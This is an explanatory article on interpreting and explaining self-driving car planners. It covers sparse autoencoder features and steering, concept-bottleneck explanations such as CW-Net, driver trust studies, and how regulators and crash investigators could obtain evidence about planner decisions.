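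The researchers could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was going left, right or straight by checking which group was most active in a scene. They hadn't used the route command to form the groups, but the planner receives that command as an input directly into the query. The result therefore shows that the sparse autoencoder preserved the command, not that the planner had looked at the street and worked out where to go.

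The overall accuracy of 98.3% also depends on how common each command is. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which together imply that 78% to 89% of the scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would therefore have been right 78% to 89% of the time.

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the features merely repeated the planner's non-visual inputs. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route commands and two invented histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving at 6 m/s. They then measured how much of the variation in the features came from each source.

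| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command, car's history, or the two combined | 67.0% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image combined with command, history or both | 18.5% |

The image affects the features, and part of its effect depends on where the car is going, as it should, since a red arrow for left-turning traffic matters only to a car turning left. But two-thirds of the variation in the features was unrelated to the image. These shares apply to the mix of inputs in the test, which gave all three commands equal weight and contrasted a stopped car with a moving one. They could be quite different on ordinary recordings.

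### Reading a feature and steering with it

To find features that respond to particular objects, the researchers edited the camera images. They used one model to propose a change that suited the scene, such as turning a green light red, and another to redraw the image. The car's history and route command stayed the same. From 1,000 scenes, they obtained 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

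In one example, editing the image to turn the traffic light red strongly changed a handful of features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. This is good evidence that the planner used something in the edited image, but weaker evidence that it used the light, because the image editor sometimes changed other things too. One failed edit put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. Another edit added a clear stop sign, but the path shortened only slightly.

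The next test was whether the features that respond to a red light also make the car brake. The researchers raised one feature at a time, rebuilt the query from the altered features and let the planner finish its plan. With $s_i$ as the typical size of feature $i$ and $\alpha$ as the strength of the push, the new value was

$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

Some features worked well for controlling the planner. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 of the scenes where it was naturally most active, and raising it further nearly always produced more braking. But feature 137 was the best of 340 active features, ranked on those same scenes.

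Among the features that responded most to the edits, a feature's response to the edited image correlated only weakly with its effect on braking (0.172, or about 3% of the variation). The two agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. An engineer who found a feature that activates at red lights and named it "stop for red light" would therefore have little basis for predicting that increasing its activation makes the car brake.

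The same gap appears with unedited images. Gagvani and colleagues compared the behaviour that normally accompanies each feature with the behaviour the feature causes when they raise it. The direction matched for 57% of features for braking, but only 40% for path curvature.

Language models show a similar pattern. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on this kind of research, reports that several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features could reliably steer what the model wrote. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduced basic results from Anthropic's work on language models, but found that steering was sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. It concludes that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical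 uses.

### A small improvement in choosing paths

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 candidate paths, the source of most of its error. They kept the planner frozen and trained a small network, called an adapter, to predict how far off each candidate's score was from the features, the candidate path and the original score.

The table compares it with two control adapters. One received the raw query instead of the features. The other had an encoder of the same size that started from random values and learned only from the scoring task.

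| Adapter | Reduction in displacement error | Average rank of chosen path (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 |
| Raw query | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The controls make this a more careful experiment than the edit to GTRS. An adapter with the raw query achieved 80% of the gain, so most of it didn't come from the features. On a planner with an average error of 1.40 metres, the 3.44% gain is about 4.8 centimetres, and the features' advantage over the raw query is about one centimetre.

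Even that centimetre is uncertain, because the researchers used the same validation scenes to decide when to stop training the adapter and to measure its error. They also report one result for each version, so it isn't clear how much the figures would vary if they trained the adapters again. The result suggests that the features hold useful information in a convenient form, but an adapter can use that information without anyone knowing what the features mean.

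### Lessons from robot arms

Neither study let an edited planner drive, even in simulation. Researchers who work on robot arms have gone further, because a failed grasp in a simulator or a laboratory has minor consequences. The robots' policies are vision-language-action models, so they resemble some driving planners.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) first checked whether a robot still works when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations. One policy, OpenVLA, normally succeeded in 68% of attempts, but it succeeded in none when a middle layer's activations were replaced by a reconstruction that preserved 99.9% of their variance. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error could select the wrong step, and the errors built up until the arm stalled. Another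 policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, outputs continuous movements and performed almost as well as before. An open-loop test like NAVSIM would miss a failure that builds up this way.

For their edits, Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by adding only the difference that the edit makes. If $h$ is the original activation vector, $z$ its features, $z'$ the edited features and $\mathrm{Dec}$ the decoder, the new activations are

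$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

If nobody changes a feature, the last two terms cancel and the robot behaves exactly as before. A version of GTRS edited this way could be compared directly with the original planner.

They also switched off randomly chosen features as a control, which the GTRS study did not do. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average when they switched off single features linked to events such as a grasp, but it was 68.7% when they switched off random ones. The selected features therefore mattered to the task, but they weren't specific to it, because removing them harmed other tasks almost as much. In the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that generates movements, removing one highly ranked feature reduced success almost to zero in most tests.

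Gentler edits can change how a robot moves without making it fail. Jin and colleagues amplified one feature by half, which made a simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and the arm still completed the task in all 30 trials. They had picked that feature at random rather than for what it seemed to represent. On a physical arm, they limited the strength of their edits because a badly tuned one could cause large movements and endanger people nearby. A bad edit could be more dangerous in a car, which has far more energy than a robot arm and drives near people who haven't agreed to take part.

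A feature may also be specific to one part of the training data. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that the large majority of features in robot policies corresponded to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. A minority were general, such as one that became active whenever the robot grasped something, and steering these had the expected effect across tasks and scenes. General features were typically active at some point in 20% to 90% of recorded episodes, which helps distinguish them from memorised ones. Policies trained on larger and more varied data had more general features.

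Driving data carries the same risk. NAVSIM includes many scenes from the same drive or location, and Motzkus and Bernhard suspected that some of their sparse autoencoders had memorised these scenes. This is partly why they chose a version with 256 features, even though one with 1,024 gave a better driving score.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue that steering single features can't expose this kind of memorisation, because an object and its usual position in training always vary together. They instead replaced whole layers of activations, recording $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations during one task and inserting them while the robot faced a different scene. The robot repeated the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, they replayed activations after moving the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old position in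 all 50 trials, and closed even if nothing was there. A driving feature that engineers have named "pedestrian at crossing" might likewise be tied to the painted stripes or to one junction, and engineers could only find out by testing scenes that separate pedestrians from those surroundings.

### What the features leave out

A planner may use information even if engineers find no feature for it. A sparse autoencoder learns to reduce its average reconstruction error, and rare events contribute little to that average, as they do to the average error in imitation learning. An autoencoder that explains 99.5% of the variance in the planner's activations may still miss the small part that makes the car brake for a child.

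Analysis can also discard rare features. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 features out of the groups because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of the 106,360 validation scenes (about 530). This is reasonable when calculating correlations, since a feature that is almost never active gives too little data. But if the planner had a feature for a child running into the road, it would probably be excluded for the same reason.

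Edits carry a related danger, because switching off a feature removes it from every scene, including ones where it was useful. Suppose a feature makes a car travel farther, which leads to a dangerous path in 50 of 10,000 scenes but in one other scene lets the car clear a railway crossing in time. Removing the feature would improve the average score but make the car more dangerous at the crossing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that steering may suppress the symptoms of a fault without changing the underlying computation. If GTRS stays on the road more often after an edit only because it selects shorter paths, whatever led it to select off-road paths may still be there.

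Editing a feature is much faster than retraining, but it produces a new planner, and evidence from the original's test miles may no longer apply. Engineers would have to test the edited planner in closed loop, including in scenes where it might have needed the removed feature. They can't list those scenes if they don't know what the feature represented.

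## Do explanations help the people who supervise the car?

The driver of a Level 2 car or the safety driver in a prototype may have only seconds to decide whether to override the planner, while an engineer can take weeks to study its internal features. An explanation is useful to these drivers if it helps them predict what the car is about to do.

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, built CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) to give such explanations in a moving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

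### Scoring paths from named concepts

CW-Net modifies Motional's experimental planner, which produces 146 candidate trajectories for each scene and turns each one into a vector $z_i$ that describes both the path and its surroundings. A final layer scores each vector, with higher scores for paths that look more like human driving. Motional trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what the experts did.

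Kenny and colleagues removed the final scoring layer and put two new parts in its place, a concept classifier $C$ and a new scoring layer $R'$:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i), \qquad \hat{i} = \arg\max_i r'_i$$

Here $c_i$ is a short list of scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the car follows candidate $\hat{i}$. The new scoring layer receives only the concept scores, so other information can affect its choice only through them. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck.

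The rest of the network stayed frozen during training. The two new parts learned to predict the concept labels for each recorded scene and to pick the same trajectory as the original planner, with equal weight on each goal. The preprint describes one dataset of 500,000 examples with eight concepts and another of 3 million with ten. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million examples for the *Nature* version.

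In an example with invented numbers, the scoring layer doubles the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and adds the score for "fast". A candidate that drives on scores 0.2 and 0.9, which totals 1.3. A candidate that brakes scores 0.8 and 0.1, which totals 1.7, so the car brakes. If an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for both, the totals become 0.9 and 0.1 and the car drives on, so the concept caused the braking.

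The driver can't run that check from the dashboard, which showed the chosen trajectory's concept scores as percentages. Suppose both candidates also scored 0.95 for "close to another vehicle". That concept would have the highest percentage on the display, but it would add the same amount to both totals and so wouldn't affect the choice. As with the yellow-marking feature in GTRS, a strongly active concept isn't necessarily the reason for a decision.

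In simulation, the modified planner's driving scores differed from the original's by less than 1%. The concept classifier did poorly on held-out recordings, averaging 54% accuracy, 23% precision and 77% recall. At those rates, for every 100 scenes that contain a concept, the classifier would correctly detect it in 77 and falsely report it in about 258 other scenes. Results varied widely between concepts. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for driving slowly but zero for being close to a cyclist.

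### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a real car with an experienced safety driver, on a closed course and a private lot. They chose an experimental planner partly because it would behave in surprising ways.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. But the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off.

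This test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the original planner drives and the concept classifier only runs alongside it, so the concept score couldn't have caused the stop. Moving the car was a useful check, but it also changed the car's position relative to everything else, so it is weaker evidence than removing the parked cars would have been.

At another location, the car always braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still braked at the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept scores. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The score correctly showed that the planner was treating an empty lane like the training scenes that contained a stopped vehicle, but it didn't show why the planner made that mistake. The researchers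 link generally higher scores for this concept on their larger track to a fault in the part that generates candidate trajectories, and the concept display can't reveal that fault.

The cyclist test is the most important for safety. The driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe, and the car stopped every time. Yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over repeated runs, the driver noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

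A later analysis found that the driver was right to be careful. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit one. A separate rule-based backup overruled the planner and stopped the car, so someone who judged the planner only by the car's behaviour would have concluded that it handled cyclists well.

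The low score was a warning, but it did not establish that the planner had failed to respond to a cyclist. The classifier failed to recognise cyclists even in the held-out recordings, so its score would probably have been low near any cyclist. The planner could still have responded through another concept, and the researchers had to examine its trajectories to establish that it hadn't.

They could do so because this planner isn't end-to-end. It receives a list of objects from a separate perception system, so they could compare that list with what the planner did. An engineer could add a similar concept layer to an end-to-end planner that scores candidates, but without a separate perception system to check, a low cyclist score wouldn't show which part of the network was at fault.

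### Did other people understand the car better?

To test whether the explanations would change other people's minds, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 US residents online and showed them videos of the three events. Half received CW-Net's explanation, while the others read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken account.

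Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it, a large effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. But someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle has reason to stop blaming the cone, whether or not they could predict the car's next move. The researchers avoided asking about the correct account because the explanation practically stated it, but the question they did ask has a milder form of the same problem.

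Unlike the team on the track, participants watching online also couldn't test an explanation themselves. People who can't check an explanation may accept a false one as readily as a true one. The main result is therefore better evidence that the explanations were persuasive than that they gave people a reliable understanding of the car.

Later, larger online studies came closer to measuring prediction. They used real driving scenes from Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team also collected data on public roads around the city. Both sources come from institutions that built the system, and neither gives the size of the improvement. Better prediction is a more useful outcome than disagreement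 with a mistaken account, but it does not show that explanations prevent crashes.

### What a concept score can hide

The planner Tomov describes acts only on concept scores. A score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Tomov's statement that the planner acts only on human-interpretable concepts is therefore imprecise.

Suppose the planner in the zebra crossing example has no concept for a pedestrian at the kerb. Its score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 1% when the kerb is empty and 4% when the woman is standing there. The correct label is "no" in both cases, and the usual loss is small for both ($-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$ and $-\ln 0.96 = 0.04$), so training on the labels hardly discourages the difference. But the scoring layer can learn to turn those three percentage points into a decision to brake. The driver sees 4%, reasonably ignores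 it, and has no explanation for the stop.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ add about the decision $y$ once the true yes-or-no labels $c$ are known:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the car brakes in half of the scenes that contain no stopped vehicle, the label "no" leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the car will brake. If a score of 4% always leads to braking and a score of 1% never does, the score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

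In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) identify several causes of leakage, including too few concepts, weak training on the concept labels, and representations that can hold more than a yes or no. They warn that leakage also makes it unsafe to correct a concept by hand. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If its concept scores also carry hidden signs that the cancer has spread, a doctor's correction to the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

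CW-Net has some of the same risk factors. It has at most ten concepts, passes on graded scores rather than yes-or-no values, and learns to classify concepts and choose paths at the same time. The version with eight concepts has three options for steering, two for speed, and a yes or no for each of the other three, which makes $3 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 48$ combinations. These are too few to distinguish 146 candidate paths, so the planner must rely on finer differences in the scores to choose between similar ones.

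Some of those differences may match the concept's name. A path that passes one metre from a parked car could reasonably score higher for "close to another vehicle" than a path that passes at 2.5 metres. But the classifier has an average F1 score of only 0.31, and the modified planner still drives about as well as the original. One likely reason is that the scores carry useful information that their names don't describe. Another is that the simulated scenes were easy enough that many different paths would have worked well. Engineers could measure the leakage, or round the scores to yes or no and see how much worse the planner drives.

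Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make a model perform worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and describes a test that measures how well the answer can be predicted using only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task. For CW-Net, an engineer could try to predict braking for red lights from the steering scores alone. If the prediction succeeded where steering should make no difference, the scores would contain information about something other than steering.

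In a 2026 paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because designers can rarely list every concept a task depends on, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will perform badly. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly when a person corrects its concepts. He adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

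This is a good argument against removing all leakage from a planner, since a car that ignores pedestrians because nobody gave it a pedestrian concept would be worse than one with a slightly misleading display. But a supervising driver has only the display to tell what the planner is responding to. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections much less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which is when the driver most needs that information.

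### Trust and justified trust

Studies of drivers and passengers often test whether explanations increase trust. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes the goal as calibrating trust, and warns that people may misuse an unreliable system if they trust it too much, or not use a reliable one if they trust it too little.

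Suppose a planner is right in 90 of 100 situations and wrong in 10. Without an explanation, a driver intervenes in 9 of the 90 and 6 of the 10. With display A, she intervenes in 3 of the 90 and 4 of the 10. With display B, she intervenes in 3 of the 90 and 9 of the 10. She takes over less often with either display, and a questionnaire might record higher trust. But she remains in danger six times with display A and once with display B, compared with four times without an explanation.

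According to research summarised in *When2Talk* (2026), people can understand and trust a car more when they are told why it acts than when they are told only what it does. Spoken explanations can also make people trust the car more and see it as more like a person, but neither effect is evidence that it drives well. The paper also cites a more promising result, that displaying a system's uncertainty can help people judge its ability more accurately.

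Too much trust is dangerous in a supervisor because it can reduce attention. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that, in a driving simulator, people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. An explanation that makes a driver more comfortable could therefore make her slower to notice failures it doesn't mention.

Wrong explanations reduce trust even when the driving is unchanged. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave 232 people simulated rides in which the car drove identically but its explanations were either accurate or contained errors. The errors lowered people's comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanations and their rating of the car's driving ability. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports whether people would choose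 to rely on the car, with yes-or-no answers converted to a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with less serious errors and 1.60 with more serious ones. If 1 means "no" and 10 means "yes", about 29%, 16% and 7% of the answers were "yes".

Whether that loss of trust was justified depends on where the explanations came from. If a separate captioner wrote them, an error may reflect a fault only in the captioner. If the planner acted on the mistaken concept, as CW-Net did beside the cone, the error is good evidence of a fault in the planner. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of explanation they are getting.

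Vague explanations can hide a car's perception errors from passengers. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared abstract explanations with specific ones that exposed either few or many of these errors. The abstract explanations concealed all the errors, but passengers didn't feel significantly safer with them than with specific explanations that exposed few errors. Passengers were most anxious when specific explanations exposed many errors, and least inclined to take over when explanations were abstract. A developer might choose abstract explanations to keep passengers calm, but a person supervising the car would then lose a reason to intervene.

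### When the car fails without a warning

Supervising a car is hardest when the system misses a hazard and gives no alert. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display can help drivers in these silent failures. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers each faced six missed hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Each event lasted about 10 seconds, from the first visible sign of the hazard to the collision.

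Twelve drivers had no extra display. Another twelve saw coloured boxes projected onto their view of the road, around the objects the system had detected. A third group saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the path ran straight through it, or both. The table shows the significant differences from driving without a display. Awareness scores averaged 5.2 and went up to 7, while trust scores averaged 45.7 and ranged from 0 to 91.

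| Display | Self-reported awareness of the situation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 | No significant change |
| Planned path | No significant change | +15.5 |
| Both | No significant change | +20.8 |

Drivers avoided the collision in about 85% of events, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Lighting and hazard visibility had much clearer effects. Drivers took control 0.6 seconds later on average at night, and they reacted about a second earlier to hazards in plain view than to hidden ones.

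The system failed in all six events, but drivers who could see its planned path still trusted it more than drivers without a display, and they did not make significantly more successful takeovers. Part of that trust may have been reasonable, because the path correctly showed what the car was about to do. But a driver who trusts a car more because its plan is clear may give too little weight to the danger of that plan.

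Wang and colleagues found that drivers who reported greater awareness were more likely to take over successfully, and their analysis suggests that displays may help indirectly by raising awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well have given a higher rating because of it. The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so they could have missed a real benefit.

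More information didn't always help, as drivers who saw both the boxes and the path reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes. The researchers had left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading people. CW-Net's dashboard, by contrast, showed its concept scores as percentages, next to a map with the detected objects and the planned path. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which combining visual and spoken explanations reduced drivers' mental workload, so how a car presents an explanation may matter as much as its content.

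The simulator drivers were probably more attentive than most owners would be. They had practised with a silent failure beforehand, and then met a new one roughly every five minutes. An owner whose car has driven well for months has much less reason to check whether a pedestrian has a box around her on the display. A missing box is also a useful sign that the car may not stop only if the driver has already seen the pedestrian, because nothing on the display would otherwise show the driver where to look.

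### Seconds to read, or hours to study

CW-Net's successes came over repeated attempts, and none depended on reading an explanation in an emergency. The driver recognised the problem with cyclists over several runs and then started the next one at a different speed. To resolve the other two cases, people had to move the car or remove the cone and try again. A test team can do this on a private track with a researcher and an engineer in the car, but a driver on a public road can't.

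Suppose an owner is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) behind a cyclist when the "close to cyclist" score fails to rise. If she takes two seconds to look down, read the list and realise what is missing, the car covers 28 metres, and she is looking away from the road for most of that distance. Drivers in the simulator took over with an average lead time of 1.1 seconds. With so little time, a bright line that runs through the cyclist is more useful than an accurate list of concepts, and a prompt to look at the road may be more useful than either.

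The same list could be very useful afterwards. An engineer reviewing the scores from a thousand encounters could find that the cyclist concept never activated, inspect the planned paths, and correct the planner before the backup failed to catch an error. A developer could also tell safety drivers about the fault before their next shift, so they would approach cyclists more slowly without having to read anything during the drive.

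When a software update changes the planner, safety drivers have to unlearn some of what they know about its faults. A driver who has learned to expect trouble near cyclists may still be watching for a fault that engineers have removed, and may have no warning of a new one near roadworks.

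## What do regulators and investigators need explained?

Regulators and investigators have more time than a driver and can demand records that drivers never receive. The evidence they need depends on their task. An approval authority decides whether a system may go on the road, an investigator reconstructs a crash, a defects agency decides whether every car with the same software has a fault, and a court decides who pays.

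Suppose all four have to deal with the same collision. A driverless car approaches a junction at 12 m/s in the straight-ahead lane, which has a red light. A car in the lane to its left has a green arrow and turns without stopping. The sun is low behind the signals. The driverless car enters the junction and hits an oncoming car that is turning across its path.

As with the red-light reports about FSD, the planner may have missed the light, used the wrong lane's signal, or detected the red light and gone anyway, in this case because it was following the car alongside.

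### Approving a system before it drives

An approval authority makes its decision before any crash, so it needs evidence that the car reliably stops at red lights, including in glare and next to a green arrow. Tests can supply much of this evidence. An explanation of how the planner decides to stop would help if it showed that the planner depends on neighbouring cars in a way that no test had covered.

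In June 2026 a UN forum approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, the first global ones according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write its contents into their own law, including the United States. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

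As of early December 2026, neither the global technical regulation nor Regulation 185 had changed what a car must do, except in countries that had already adopted the same rules themselves. Countries covered by the global regulation are expected to start incorporating all or part of it, or to explain in writing why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 is still formally a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Blocking it would require objections from more than a fifth of them.

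Both texts require a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes UN vehicle regulations. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global text sets no single performance threshold.

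In a safety case, the manufacturer might claim that the car stops at red lights throughout its permitted area, and support this with thousands of simulated approaches. This explains why the manufacturer believes the system is safe, but the manufacturer doesn't have to explain why the planner chooses any particular path. The authority may not receive the whole argument either. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), which proposes an approval process, recommends a shorter safety case report because the full version may be impractical to scrutinise.

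The safety standard is also open to interpretation. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that standard. They may compare the car with data on human drivers, define the behaviour they expect, or combine the two. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

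National rules differ more in who checks the evidence than in whether they ask for reasons:

- The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, published on EUR-Lex, its law database. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft because its tests concentrated on other vehicles and gave too little attention to pedestrians and cyclists in cities. UN regulations can enter EU law as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules, according to the European Commission (2025).
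- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, the "careful and competent" human driver. The government planned to bring the full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027.
- In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can check afterwards. It did so on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) asks for the process and technical data behind the certification, including any decision that a federal standard didn't apply to a car without pedals or a steering wheel.
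- China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A separate mandatory Chinese standard for automated-driving data recorders took effect that month.

### Reconstructing the crash

The investigator's first source is the car's data recorder, which the UN rules call the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. The British research company TRL compares it to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. Its time-stamped entries show, for example, when automated driving was active and when the system braked or signalled. The detailed rules are in an annex to each UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated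 Driving* (2026) reports that the group responsible for these rules agreed definitions for detected objects in February 2026.

In the red-light case, such a log could show that the automated system was driving, that the car was travelling at 12 m/s, and that it braked only just before impact. These facts fit all three explanations equally well. Even a log of detected traffic lights might not show which one is correct, because the planner may not have relied on those detections.

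Deciding in advance what else to store is hard. In the Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era*, a Japanese government working group heard a warning that indiscriminate collection could leave a mass of useless data and still miss what matters. Engineers can choose to store the messages that pass between modules in a modular pipeline, but for an end-to-end planner the safest choice is the raw sensor data, since nobody knows beforehand which detail the network will respond to. The amount is manageable for a single crash. Eight cameras taking 20 images a second for 30 seconds produce 4,800 images, or 2.4 gigabytes at half a megabyte each.

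If the investigator has those images and the exact version of the planner, she can replay the moment. Once the replay reproduces the original trajectory, she can change one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the recording | If it missed the light | If it used the wrong lane's light | If it registered red and went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the glare | Stops | Goes | Goes |
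| Turn the green arrow red | Goes | Stops | Goes |
| Make the car alongside stop | Goes | Goes | Stops |

This tells the investigator what the trajectory depended on, and she doesn't have to interpret the network's activations or trust any text it produces. Real results may be harder to interpret. The planner might go only when the light is hard to make out and the car alongside is moving. Removing either condition would then stop it, because the cause is the combination. Editing an image may also introduce flaws that themselves change the plan. Some planners start from random noise, so she needs the same random numbers to reproduce the path.

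Japan raised these problems at the UN in October 2026 in a paper on end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper lists limited visibility into decisions, difficulty reproducing behaviour, and difficulty finding root causes after accidents. Japan proposes that countries agree on the issues, then discuss requirements specific to end-to-end systems, before amending the regulations. The proposal suggests that the existing regulations have no such requirements.

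Someone outside the company should be able to run the replay, because the manufacturer has an interest in the answer. The UK's 2024 Act provides for inspectors who, like air-accident investigators, investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. These inspectors can demand information from companies, but that power is of little use for a replay if the car never kept a recording, or if the company has replaced the planner and can no longer run the old version.

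### Deciding whether the whole fleet has the fault

A defects agency needs to know how often the failure happens and under what conditions, and the cause determines where it should look. If the planner missed the light, every car with those cameras may be at risk when the sun is low. If it used the wrong lane's signal, the danger is at junctions with separate arrows, or might be at only one of them if the map was wrong. If it followed the car alongside, the fault could appear at any junction with two lanes, in any weather. The agency can ask the manufacturer to replay thousands of recorded approaches of each kind, and compare the results with reported violations.

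In the United States, NHTSA's standing order requires makers to report qualifying crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue this reporting for three years with streamlined requirements, which it said would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

The public versions of these reports don't contain enough information for an outsider to identify a cause. Tesla withholds three fields as confidential business information: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. According to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*, Tesla had withheld the description in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. NHTSA receives the full reports, so the redactions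 mainly limit researchers, journalists and crash victims.

Hill and Parkinson raised the problem in their November 2026 account of fatal-crash filings, and the news site Electrek has matched several redacted filings to known crashes. One crash was near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026, when a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned lorry and a man who had stopped to help its driver. Three people died. Tesla's filing lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 71 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. The filing appeared among those for September, more than three months after the crash. In another crash, a Model Y left a road in El Dorado Hills, California, on 12 September, hit a tree and caught fire, killing three of the four people inside. According to Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA*, neither filing establishes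 that the software caused the crash, or whether Autopilot or FSD was on.

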